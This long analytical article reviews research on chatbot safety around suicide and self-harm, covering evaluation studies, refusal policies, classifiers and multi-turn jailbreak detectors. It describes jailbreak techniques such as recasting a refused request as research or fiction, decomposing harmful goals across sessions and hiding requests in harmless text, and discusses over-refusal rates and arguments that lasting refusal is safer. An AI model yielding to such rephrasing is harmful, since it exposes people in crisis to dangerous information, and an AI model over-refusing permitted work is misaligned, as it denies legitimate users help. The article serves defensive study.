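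Direct answers are sometimes appropriate, since some of the medium-risk questions ask for help and most of the very-low-risk ones ask for public statistics. Stamatis and colleagues describe Ash as better at matching its directness to the risk, but it answered fewer of the very-low-risk questions than of the medium-risk ones. A support service may have good reason to turn a question about statistics back to the person asking, but these figures are still stronger evidence that Ash is cautious than that it is well calibrated.

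### Rewording after a refusal

In a 2025 study, Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University tested whether six models would keep refusing self-harm requests after the user changed the stated purpose. Schoene first told the models that she intended to harm herself, and they refused to help. When she then said that the question was hypothetical or for research, several models gave detailed instructions, in some cases within two turns, according to Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions*. Only Pi, a chatbot designed for companionship, refused throughout.

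The stated intention and the research excuse came in the same conversation, so the models had all the information needed to connect the two, but they gave the later message more weight. Cumulative refusal targets this failure, and here it wouldn't require memory of other chats.

The original study ran each conversation once per model. Stamatis and colleagues replayed its two scripts (nine turns on self-harm and 11 on suicide) 100 times on each of several models and found almost no unsafe replies. Even GPT-4o, an older model included to match the original study, was safe on more than 99% of turns. However, they used GPT-4o through the developer interface instead of the ChatGPT app, and OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies. A fixed script also can't adjust to a refusal as Schoene could, and developers can train models against a script once it is published.

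Their scoring makes the remaining failures look rarer than a user might find them. GPT-5.2 gave 12 unsafe replies in 1,100 turns of the suicide script, or 1.1%. But those turns made up 100 conversations, and the 12 replies could have come from as many as 12 of them. If 12% of conversations fail, a user who runs the script ten times has a 72% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. If all 12 replies came from two conversations, the chance is 18%. A count of failed conversations would have made it possible to calculate which estimate is closer.

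In a shorter test, Stamatis and colleagues sent ten suicide and self-harm prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and followed each reply with one line giving an innocent reason for asking. The share of harmful replies rose from 44% to 54% for GPT-5.1 and fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2. The chatbot Ash had the lowest share after the first message but the largest proportional increase, from 0.4% to 10%. The counts for the OpenAI models are all multiples of ten out of 1,000, which suggests that they may come from fewer than 1,000 separate replies.

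On *SimpleSafetyTests*, an older set of plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, GPT-5.1 gave a safe reply all 2,000 times. Its failure rate was therefore either zero or 44%, depending on which published test the evaluator chose. A test that every current model passes can still catch a serious mistake in a new release, but evaluators can learn little from it about how much pressure the safeguard can withstand.

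Northeastern's 2026 study tested eight chatbots on 16 conditions, including eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and postpartum depression. Over hundreds of conversations, Schoene and Canca either stated a fictional user's intentions openly or disguised them, for example as research for a novel. Most models now resisted repeated attempts to get harmful information about suicide and self-harm. For many other conditions, they provided it with little prompting, and disguising the user's intent made failure more likely. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81%, while Claude was the safest overall.

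The 81% failure rate doesn't apply to suicide and self-harm, where most models did well. Three chatbots got the same figure, perhaps because each failed at least once on 13 of the 16 conditions, which is 81%. Northeastern University gives the rates without explaining how they were calculated. If this reading is right, the figure measures how many subjects the weakness affects rather than how often conversations fail, and a user asking one question once would usually face a much lower risk.

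Together, the two studies suggest that companies fixed the failures that had drawn publicity and lawsuits but left similar ones unfixed elsewhere. Those gaps matter for self-harm too, because a person in crisis may ask about medication or not eating without mentioning suicide.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) compares matched conversations between 18 chatbots and simulated teenagers. The matched conversations differ in little except whether the teenager challenges a limit that the chatbot has set. Challenging the limit raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for diagnosing a mental health condition and 9.7 for advice on medication. These increases don't concern suicide directly, but they are larger than the 2 to 6 points that Li and colleagues found for rewording harmful requests.

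When the simulated teenager declined help from other people, chatbots failed to address the teenager's reliance on them 17.6 percentage points more often. Adding a prompt about teenage users cut that increase to 1.6 points. Even with the prompt, chatbots broke the rule against diagnosing mental health conditions in 60% of the conversations where the rule applied.

### Longer conversations with simulated users

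Fixed scripts stop working in long conversations because each user message has to fit the chatbot's last reply. Most large tests therefore use simulated users, which are language models playing a person with a set history and goal.

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind, SIM-VAIL, in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*. They created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action or describing suffering as admirable. Each user talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another language model rated every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

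Concerning behaviour generally increased as conversations went on, faster for users with mania or psychosis and more gradually for those with depression. The conversations fell into four groups, in which the risk stayed low, built up slowly, appeared early and remained, or rose and then fell. Someone who read only the last reply would miss the danger in conversations where the risk had fallen, and couldn't tell whether a remaining risk had built up slowly or appeared early.

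The simulated users had instructions to probe the chatbot, so the rise over time may come from their messages becoming more extreme rather than from the safeguards weakening. A cleaner test would send the same message after conversation histories of different lengths. SIM-VAIL could also end a conversation early once it had detected what it was testing for, so the conversations that lasted ten turns aren't representative of the rest.

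A later version in *Nature Medicine*, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), added a validation study with clinicians. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* reports that intervening early reduced concerning behaviour and that the effect lasted through the next five turns. A safeguard that waits for an explicit request may therefore act too late to do the most good.

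SIM-VAIL measures whether a chatbot agrees with, encourages or plays down harmful thinking. It doesn't measure how easily someone can extract dangerous information, because its designers barred the simulated users from asking for step-by-step self-harm instructions. Its results are therefore compatible with Northeastern's finding that most models now refuse requests about suicide.

The largest of these tests comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Its August 2026 evaluation used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations contained just over a million messages in total, an average of about 20 messages, or ten turns, each. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges scored.

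Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support far more often than older ones. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a task. Recent models still helped with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and in a few conversations they helped with farewell notes.

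*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, from Axios, reports that help and harm increasingly appeared in the same reply. A model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the text the user had asked for. This is an improvement over older models, which more often supplied the text without urging the user to seek support, but such a reply would fully pass a test that checks only for a hotline number.

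Transluce also compared consumer apps with the developer interfaces that most testers use. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps weren't generally safer, so other tests run through developer interfaces are easier to trust, at least for current models. Transluce couldn't make this comparison for the older models linked to the deaths because they are no longer available in the apps.

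Clinicians can also play the user. Mpathic, a company, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each and used them to test six models on suicide risk. The models handled explicit risk fairly well but often missed subtle signs, and the company's co-founder said the quality of advice tends to fall in long conversations. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that leading AI labs pay Mpathic for advice on improving their models, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject. But the finding agrees with Transluce's and with *SAFE-Teen*, where chatbots without the added prompt failed in 52% of the conversations that tested indirect signs of suicide risk.

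In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published DistressBench. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google identified the user's distress but failed to refer the person to help in about 35% of test conversations. The headline wrongly presents this figure as a share of chatbots. The problem was worst in conversations of several turns, where models offered sympathy instead of a referral.

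### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash to measure how often failures happen in ordinary use, which tests with invented users can't show. Half the conversations were from September 2025 and half from December, and the users had consented to the use of their data. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, so the company was largely auditing its own product.

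Ash has two layers of protection. The conversational model can offer crisis resources in its replies, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with the same information. For the audit, a language model read every conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible signs of suicide risk or self-injury. The classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the rest and found 80 that contained such signs. In 77 of the 80, the conversational model had given crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

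Three failures amount to 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those flagged. On the published tests, Ash's conversational model gave harmful replies to between 0.4% and 10% of suicide and self-harm prompts. The audit's rates are lower, but the two sets of figures measure different things. The audit counted a failure only when someone at risk received no crisis resources, so a conversation in which Ash gave a hotline number and also said something harmful would have passed. The tests also left out the classifier and consisted of difficult prompts, whereas most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with self-harm.

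The true number of missed cases could also be higher. If the language model did not flag a conversation, a psychologist read it only if it came up some other way. For the December batch, a conversation needed a flag in at least three of the four readings, compared with one in September, and the number flagged fell from 576 to 224. The stricter threshold may have excluded some of the subtler cases. Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound.

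The audit gives good evidence that Ash's two layers usually direct people to help when they mention self-harm in ordinary use. It can't show what a determined user could get from Ash, or how often a general chatbot fails. A small failure rate affects more people on a larger service. OpenAI has estimated that about a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 0.38% of them got no crisis resources, that would be about 3,800 people a week.

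Some of the most useful findings show why a user's history matters. One user had explained a private set of symbols for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only the symbols, the classifier didn't flag them, but the conversational model recognized them and offered crisis resources. In one of the three failures, the user had received crisis resources a week before the conversation and received them again three days after it. That session was a failure on its own, but the user's history showed it to be a gap in care that was otherwise working. The user later left a comment thanking Ash for its help that day.

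### Choices that decide the result

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their design. Evaluators decide who plays the user, how long the conversation lasts and what counts as a failure, and each choice can change the result more than a new version of the model would.

A simulated user should behave like the people the safeguard is meant to protect. By default, a language model tends to play a distressed person who explains everything clearly, but many real people don't. Transluce improved its simulated users with anonymized data on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic extracted the patterns themselves, so no conversations left the companies, but Transluce depended on them for the data. Other evaluators could start from transcripts that users have donated and have the model write only the next reply. Transcripts don't show how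 the person felt afterwards, so Morrin also wants researchers to follow up on outcomes such as sleep and contact with services.

The number of turns should match the failure under study. Two or three are enough to test whether an excuse undoes a refusal, and ten to 15 can show whether a chatbot detects indirect signs. Both are far shorter than the months of conversation in the Raine case, so claims about long use require at least some test conversations of hundreds of turns. Tests also need enough repetitions to catch occasional failures. SIM-VAIL ran each pairing of user and chatbot three times. If a failure occurs in one conversation out of ten, three runs have a 73% chance of missing it.

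Clinicians should write the failure criteria and check how the automated judge applies them. In Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues' *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a broad test of how chatbots affect people, a majority of expert ratings agreed with the automated judge in 83% of the cases reviewed. That is good agreement for such subjective questions, but too low for counting rare failures without a human check. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that most tests concentrate on emergencies and define success broadly, which leaves out much of what people discuss.

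Above all, evaluators should keep three scores apart, because a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another:

| Failure | What to record | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Giving dangerous information | Whether any reply in the conversation contains it, and at which turn | A cold refusal that leaves the person without support |
| Missing distress | How many turns pass between the first sign and an offer of help | An offer of help followed by the dangerous information |
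| Encouraging harm | Whether replies endorse, romanticize or deepen harmful thinking | Failure to notice someone who hints at danger but never asks for anything |

Combining these into one number would also hide differences between models. In ImpactBench, the gap between the best and worst of ten models was 38.6 points for avoiding harmful behaviour but only 15.9 for showing helpful behaviour.

None of these tests directly measures whether a chatbot uses what it has learned about a user's intent. To test this, an evaluator could send the same ambiguous request by itself, after a harmless conversation, and after an equally long conversation in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot is more careful only in the third case, it is using the disclosure. If it is equally careful in the second, it may just be reacting to the conversation's length. The evaluator could then put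 the disclosure in one chat and the request in another to see whether the protection remains when the user starts a new chat.

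## Deciding how a model should answer after it has refused

When a user rephrases a refused request, the right reply depends on how much weight the model should still give the user's first message. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that they want to hurt someone, perhaps themselves, and ask for information that would help. After the model refuses, the user asks for the same information again, saying it is for a university essay or a novel. The second message could come from an attacker trying out an excuse, a person in crisis, or a novelist whose first message was a clumsy joke.

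### Four ways to respond

The model could judge the new message without considering the earlier conversation. This works for the novelist, but it is also the failure that Northeastern's 2025 study found.

Under cumulative refusal, the model judges each later request in light of the user's first message. It declines anything that would bring the user closer to the aim stated there, whatever reason the user now gives. It can still help structure the essay, discuss the history or ethics of the subject, or ask why the user wants to hurt someone.

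A safe partial answer gives general information and leaves out the detail a person would need to act on it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, prescribed such answers for information with both harmful and legitimate uses, but called a flat refusal appropriate in cases of malicious intent. That version dates from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a revision in August 2026.

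A model could also end the conversation. Anthropic gave two models this ability in its consumer apps in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes it as a last resort for persistently harmful or abusive conversations, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed. The models could also end a chat if the user asked. Anthropic told them not to use the feature when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, and that may well rule it out when a user has just talked of hurting someone. Ending the chat would also do little to stop a persistent user, who could immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case AI models have welfare, not as a security measure.

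For some requests, it makes no difference whether a model judges the message alone or uses cumulative refusal. OpenAI's 2025 rules forbid giving a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context, including in answer to historical or informational questions. A model following that rule would refuse the essay request even without seeing the first message. The choice matters for information that a model would normally give but should withhold from someone who has just stated a harmful purpose.

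Anthropic's guidelines for its Claude models give the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should normally answer, but should refuse if the user adds that the knife is for killing their sister. The guidelines then allow, but do not require, Claude to stay more wary for the rest of the interaction, even if the user claims to be joking or asks for something else.

The same guidelines suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending a message and choosing the best reply for all of them. After a refusal, the model should imagine people who would have sent all of the user's messages, not only the last one. Suppose that 5 in every 1,000 people who ask the essay question as their first message intend harm, compared with 100 in every 1,000 who ask it after stating a harmful aim, and that helping one harmful user does 50 times as much damage as helping one honest user does good.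 Answering is then worthwhile only if fewer than one user in 51, or about 2%, intends harm, so the model should answer the first group (0.5%) and refuse the second (10%).

These numbers are invented, but they show that how much a stated aim should count depends on the possible harm. If the damage were only twice the benefit, the limit would be one in three, and the model should answer both groups. The example also shows that a model can be right to refuse people who are probably honest. Since 90% of the second group are honest, the model has good reason to word its refusal without accusing anyone.

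### Carrying intent forward

Within one chat, the model can normally still read the first message. The developer has to ensure that this message affects the later reply, through training, instructions, or a separate check on the reply.

OpenAI took the first route in updates announced in May 2026, training ChatGPT to let earlier signs of risk change how it answers a later request. In internal tests of difficult cases, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

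The company also tested adding notes about earlier risk to everyday chats and found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. But everyday chats are a poor test for over-refusal, which would mostly affect people with legitimate questions about the same sensitive subjects.

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) measured that problem more directly in *Friend or Foe*. They made small grammatical changes to harmful requests so that they read like general-knowledge questions. In a multiple-choice test, four models identified the intent of the original requests as harmful at least 99% of the time. After the rewording, the models attributed 94% to 99% of the requests to general curiosity.

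Ding and colleagues then tried three defences of their own. In the first, they instructed the model to work out the user's true intent before replying, however the question was phrased. In the second, they instructed it to consider whether its answer could enable harm. In the third, they gave Qwen-2.5, a small open model, extra training on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, each with a written analysis of the user's intent. They measured over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 legitimate requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running program.

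| Defence | Attack success, Qwen-2.5 | Attack success, GPT-4.1 | Attack success, DeepSeek-R1 | Legitimate requests refused, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 72% | 78% | 4% |
| Instruction to analyse intent | 55% | 16% | 12% | 16% |
| Instruction to consider harm | 40% | 50% | 44% | 8% |
| Training on intent analysis | 25% | not tested | not tested | 25% |

All three defences reduced attack success but increased over-refusal. Training gave the best protection on Qwen-2.5, but the model then refused a quarter of the legitimate requests, about six times as many as before.

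Ding and colleagues conclude that analysing the user's intent works better than predicting the harm in an answer. This was true on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but on Qwen-2.5 the instruction about harm stopped more attacks and caused half as much over-refusal. They measured over-refusal only on Qwen-2.5, so it is not known how much over-refusal accompanied the much better results on the two larger models.

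Four older defences gave less consistent results. Paraphrasing the user's message before passing it to the model raised the attack success rate by 10 percentage points on GPT-4.1 and 8 on DeepSeek-R1. An existing intent-analysis method cut the rate to 6% on DeepSeek-R1 but only to 64% on Qwen-2.5. A developer can't assume that a defence that works on one model will work on another.

These tests used single messages with no earlier refusal, so the models had to infer intent from wording designed to hide it. In the essay exchange, the user has already stated the aim, and models recognize openly harmful requests almost perfectly. A policy that responds only to stated harmful aims should cause less over-refusal than these defences did, since most people with legitimate questions never state a harmful aim. But it would miss everyone who hides their aim from the start.

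Later training can accidentally undo a safeguard. When Ding and colleagues trained two small models on 500 harmless questions phrased in the same indirect style, attack success rose from 56% to 100% on one and from 48% to 96% on the other. Developers who rely on training to make a model consider the intent behind earlier refused requests need to repeat their safety tests after every update, including those unrelated to safety.

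A separate check leaves the model unchanged. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from three language-model components. The first assesses the intent behind the user's message, the second looks for harm in the draft reply, and the third resolves any disagreement before the reply goes out. An innocent-looking request can lead to a dangerous reply, and a reply on a sensitive subject can be appropriate given what the user asked for.

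The check wrongly blocked 6.2% of sensitive but legitimate requests, compared with 11.6% for a single model reasoning step by step. When attackers who knew the check's structure disguised their intent, 7.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 21.9% against the single model. Better design can evidently reduce both kinds of error at once. Because the extra steps take time and money, Thota and colleagues recommend the full process mainly for uncertain or high-risk cases. The check also works on one message and its reply, so a developer would have to supply the user's earlier statement for it to help in the essay exchange.

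### What a partial answer gives away

Partial answers are attractive because they seem to teach an honest student something without giving an attacker the crucial detail. But a partial answer that is reasonable for a stranger may be unwise for someone who has stated a harmful aim. For example, OpenAI's 2025 rules list as acceptable a reply that declines to give bomb-making steps and then offers to explain the general engineering process behind harmless devices. Someone who has announced a target could use even that explanation to work out what to ask next.

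Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, studied attacks in which the user never asks the whole question. A language model with its refusals removed split each of 600 harmful goals into five innocent-looking questions. Eight models answered the questions separately, and the first model combined each set of answers. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and 19.2% in part, the highest partial rate of the eight. Its combined answers were still competitive with the other models' in how much they would help someone pursue the harmful goal.

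Liao and colleagues see partial refusal as the critical weakness, because a model can recognize a risk and still supply fragments that become useful in combination. An outright refusal leaves little to combine. The researchers contrast GPT-5.2 with DeepSeek-Chat, which refused 11.1% of the questions outright and whose combined answers were less harmful.

The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from partial refusals. Of the 3,000 answers from GPT-5.2, about 577 were partial refusals and about 2,369 were not refusals, so the full answers may account for most of the harm. The two models also differ in many ways besides how they refuse. A direct test would replace the partial refusals with outright refusals, combine each set of answers again and measure how much less useful the result became.

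The same problem can arise within one chat, where several partial answers, each acceptable on its own, can add up to the answer the model first refused. A model that gives partial answers after a refusal should therefore judge each draft together with everything it has already told the user. Spotting fragments in separate chats requires other tools, such as the search method Liao and colleagues propose.

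A model that gives a partial answer should also say that it is partial. Anthropic wants Claude to make clear when it is holding something back, rather than pass off a weaker answer as its best, but Claude doesn't have to explain why. This seems a sensible compromise, because an honest user knows to clarify the request or look elsewhere, while an attacker learns little about what to change.

### The case for lasting caution

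The user in Northeastern's scripts never retracted the intention to self-harm or claimed that the model had misunderstood. Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, argue that a research excuse therefore does not cancel the original intention. They want certain disclosures to trigger "child-proof" protections that are much harder to get around. These would cover suicide, self-harm, partner violence, mass shootings and explosives.

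They also argue that delay itself is valuable. "Self-harm and suicide can also be impulsive, so just delaying it is useful," Canca told Northeastern University's news service. A model that keeps refusing for an hour may have helped if the most dangerous impulse passes in that time, even if the user could eventually have got an answer.

For support, Schoene and Canca cite a 2010 review by Julia Florentine and Catherine Crane on preventing suicide by limiting access to methods. Withholding information is a weaker barrier than withholding the method itself, because the user may find the information elsewhere. Schoene and Canca accept that much of what the models gave them is available on other platforms, but point out that it is harder to find and digest there and is not tailored to the reader.

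Other suicide-prevention research suggests that what happens during the delay matters too. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues cite evidence that asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. They also cite an analysis of nearly 50 years of trials that found treatments addressing suicide directly worked more consistently than those that avoided the subject. They suggest that continued conversation may itself lessen the effect of impulsivity.

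This research supports having the model withhold the method and keep talking with the person. It offers much less support for a bare refusal, which delays the information but leaves the person alone with the impulse. Even the case for continuing to talk is an inference from clinical work with people. Schoene and Canca tested models rather than people, and Judd and colleagues say their results can't show how a chatbot's replies affect individuals.

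### The case against

People change their minds, and they say things they don't mean. Someone who writes in anger that they could kill a colleague may want help an hour later with a complaint to the personnel department. If that one sentence affects all the model's later answers, the user is penalised for a passing mood, and the model may be useless for writing the complaint that would calm the situation.

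Many follow-up messages only correct a misunderstanding. If a model discounts every explanation given after a refusal, wrongly refused users lose the remedy that worked best in Zheng and colleagues' tests. This is a strong objection to counting earlier refusals against a user. It is a weaker objection to counting stated harmful aims, because most wrongly refused users never stated one.

Developers also have to decide which explanations to believe when they can't verify any. Anthropic says Claude should generally answer a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication and overdoses, unless the business running the service has asked for more caution or the context makes the claim implausible, as an earlier disclosure of suicidal thoughts would. OpenAI's 2025 rules are stricter about political persuasion aimed at a particular person. If the model wrote it for users who say they are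 the target, anyone could get it by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

Schoene and Canca concede that users can easily get around lasting caution by never mentioning the harmful aim. Attackers will learn this quickly, so the policy will mostly affect people who are candid or impulsive. That makes it more useful for helping someone in crisis than for stopping a planned attack. But a cold response would then go to people who have just been honest about being at risk, and could teach them to say less next time.

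Judd and colleagues found similar coldness in OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicidal thoughts, such as hopelessness or a previous suicide attempt, one in each message. The therapists also labelled the 829 replies for whether the model acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, pointed to help and invited the person to keep talking about it.

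The model invited further discussion in only 14% of its replies. By the seventh message, an invitation was 16% as likely as at the first, and for a user who mentioned past self-injury at that point, the estimated chance was 0.8%. Yet the model still engaged with the user and noticed the danger: it almost always expressed empathy, and it acknowledged the risk more often as the conversation went on. Judd and colleagues regard the decline in invitations as a hazard in its own right, because someone who confides in a chatbot to avoid stigma may feel rejected when it stops inviting them to talk.

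The study covers one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. Each message added both a risk factor and another turn, so either the disclosures or the length of the conversation could have caused the change. An equally long conversation without the disclosures would have helped to separate the two effects.

A developer can avoid this kind of withdrawal by controlling the model's willingness to talk separately from the information it will provide. After a disclosure, the model becomes stricter about information but stays just as willing to talk. Similarly, under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should never assume that an unhelpful reply is automatically safe. Where life is at risk, Claude should by default refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise.

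### What a policy must specify

A policy must first specify what should change the model's later answers. An earlier refusal is a poor basis because models refuse inconsistently. A user's stated intention is much better evidence. Schoene and Canca call for clear standards on which statements should count, and knew of no standard approach as of 2025. OpenAI goes further and trains ChatGPT to respond to subtle signs that build up over a conversation. This can catch people who never state their intention, but it will also catch more people who have no such intention. A reasonable policy would have the model respond to weak signs with a question or an offer of support, and refuse only when the user clearly states an intention.

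The policy must also define which topics the caution covers. OpenAI's updates deal with suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and the company may extend similar methods to biology and cybersecurity. Within a conversation, caution should depend on the user's aim rather than on keywords. After a user discloses suicidal thoughts, a question about medication may need a more careful answer, but a request for help with a spreadsheet does not.

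Anthropic's guidelines allow this caution to last for the rest of the interaction. OpenAI keeps its notes about earlier risk for an unspecified "limited time", and consulted mental health experts on how long the model should consider them. The argument from delay can justify caution only for as long as an impulsive crisis might last. Someone planning an attack may wait much longer, so one time limit is unlikely to suit both cases.

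Rules for when a model can stop being cautious after a refusal are the hardest to write, and published rules offer the least guidance on them. A new purpose for the same request shouldn't be enough, because the user hasn't withdrawn the aim they stated earlier. A correction that explains the first message is better evidence, as when a user says that "I want to kill him" was about a character and the earlier messages do discuss a plot. A plain retraction is stronger evidence than a new purpose but weaker than such a correction, and the model could accept it for information that would do little damage if the user were lying. Schoene and Canca suggest limiting some functions to users with verified credentials, which would give a real nurse access that typing "I'm a nurse" can't. For methods of self-harm, a developer could reasonably decide that the model should stay cautious whatever the user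 types in the same chat, as long as it keeps talking to them.

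## Judging a whole conversation instead of each message

OpenAI's gains within single conversations came from training the model itself. A developer who also runs a separate safety classifier has to choose how much of the conversation to give it. More text provides more evidence, but it also costs more to process and includes more irrelevant material. A detector that uses the whole conversation is worthwhile only if it outperforms a good filter that uses less of it.

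### The baseline to beat

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the company's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, and used Claude to generate training examples from it. One classifier then checked only the user's input, and another checked only the model's output. On 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the two classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant change.

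Some persistent people still got through. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody managed all eight in the first five days, but four did by the end of the seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions. Anthropic gave participants automatic grading and left the classifiers unchanged all week, which made the task easier than a real attack. Anthropic said that in ordinary use it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, but that requires looking at more than one message at a time.

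In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor. They had found that attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its reply so that it looked innocent without the prompt. Their new "exchange classifier" checks the prompt, then checks the reply as the model writes it, using the prompt and the rest of the conversation as context. It can stop a harmful reply partway through.

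The production system adds a first stage that takes little compute and uses the model's internal activity to pick out suspicious exchanges. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. In a month of tests on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers, people a company invites to attack its system, spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack answered all eight. That is a very good result, but the bounty programme had also found no attack that answered all eight on the previous version, and experts outside the programme later broke that version with automated tools and a lot of effort.

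Anthropic presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues' version of the two separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the drop came before the change to reading prompts and replies together.

The exchange classifier uses earlier text to judge the current reply, so it falls between per-message refusal and intent tracking. But it uses that text mainly to interpret the reply, not to infer what the user is trying to obtain. The red-teaming results don't show how much of the benefit comes from reading the latest prompt and how much comes from reading earlier turns.

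Even the overall benefit is less certain than it looks. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the two separate classifiers and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by more than half. But at the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and would still have produced two or fewer about one time in five. The two systems also guarded different Claude models.

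### How false alarms add up

If a filter's errors are independent, an honest user's chance of being wrongly flagged at least once grows with each message, just as a persistent attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. With a false-positive rate of 1%, or one harmless message in 100 wrongly flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 messages is 39%. To keep that chance at 1%, the rate per message would have to be 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.02%. Even Anthropic's rate of 0.05% would give about a 2.5% chance of a false alarm over 50 messages.

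In practice, errors aren't independent. The filter may flag a toxicologist's chat repeatedly and never flag one about holiday plans, so false alarms affect fewer conversations than the formula predicts. Finding the true rate requires running the filter on whole harmless conversations.

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) found that one of their classifiers wrongly flagged 11% of harmless prompts when each prompt arrived complete. When they presented the same material as conversations and counted a conversation as blocked if any turn was flagged, the classifier blocked every harmless conversation. The accumulation of false alarms over many turns probably doesn't fully explain this, since with independent errors at the 11% rate, a harmless conversation would need about 40 turns to have a 99% chance of being blocked. The classifier's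 threshold came from complete prompts and may not have suited fragments.

A false-positive rate per message therefore can't be compared with one per conversation.

### How a detector combines messages

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage detector. First, a small language model converts each message, from either side, into a list of numbers summarizing it. The model processes messages separately and uses at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text) from each. A second network then compares the summaries, using their order and who wrote each message, and can also refer back to particular words in any message. It estimates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak, and the system raises an alarm if that probability exceeds a set threshold. As the conversation continues,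 the system can update the estimate by encoding the newest message and rerunning the second stage on everything so far.

Splitting the work this way reduces computation a lot. For 24 full-length messages, a standard network that compares every token with every other would make about 38 million comparisons per layer. Encoding the messages separately takes about 1.6 million, and the second stage adds relatively few.

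In June 2026, Hu and colleagues at the security vendor Zscaler published results from testing the detector on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. It flagged 92.1% of the jailbreaks (its recall), and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks (its precision). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is high only if both are. The detector's F1 was 0.9394, compared with 0.8691 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems. The detector wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless conversations, compared with 5.8% for Claude.

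Since the detector made fewer errors of both kinds, its lead over Claude doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It had the advantage of training on 98,626 conversations, some from the same sources as the test, though Hu and colleagues removed close matches. The F1 scores would be lower in real traffic, where jailbreaks are far rarer than the 42% in this test.

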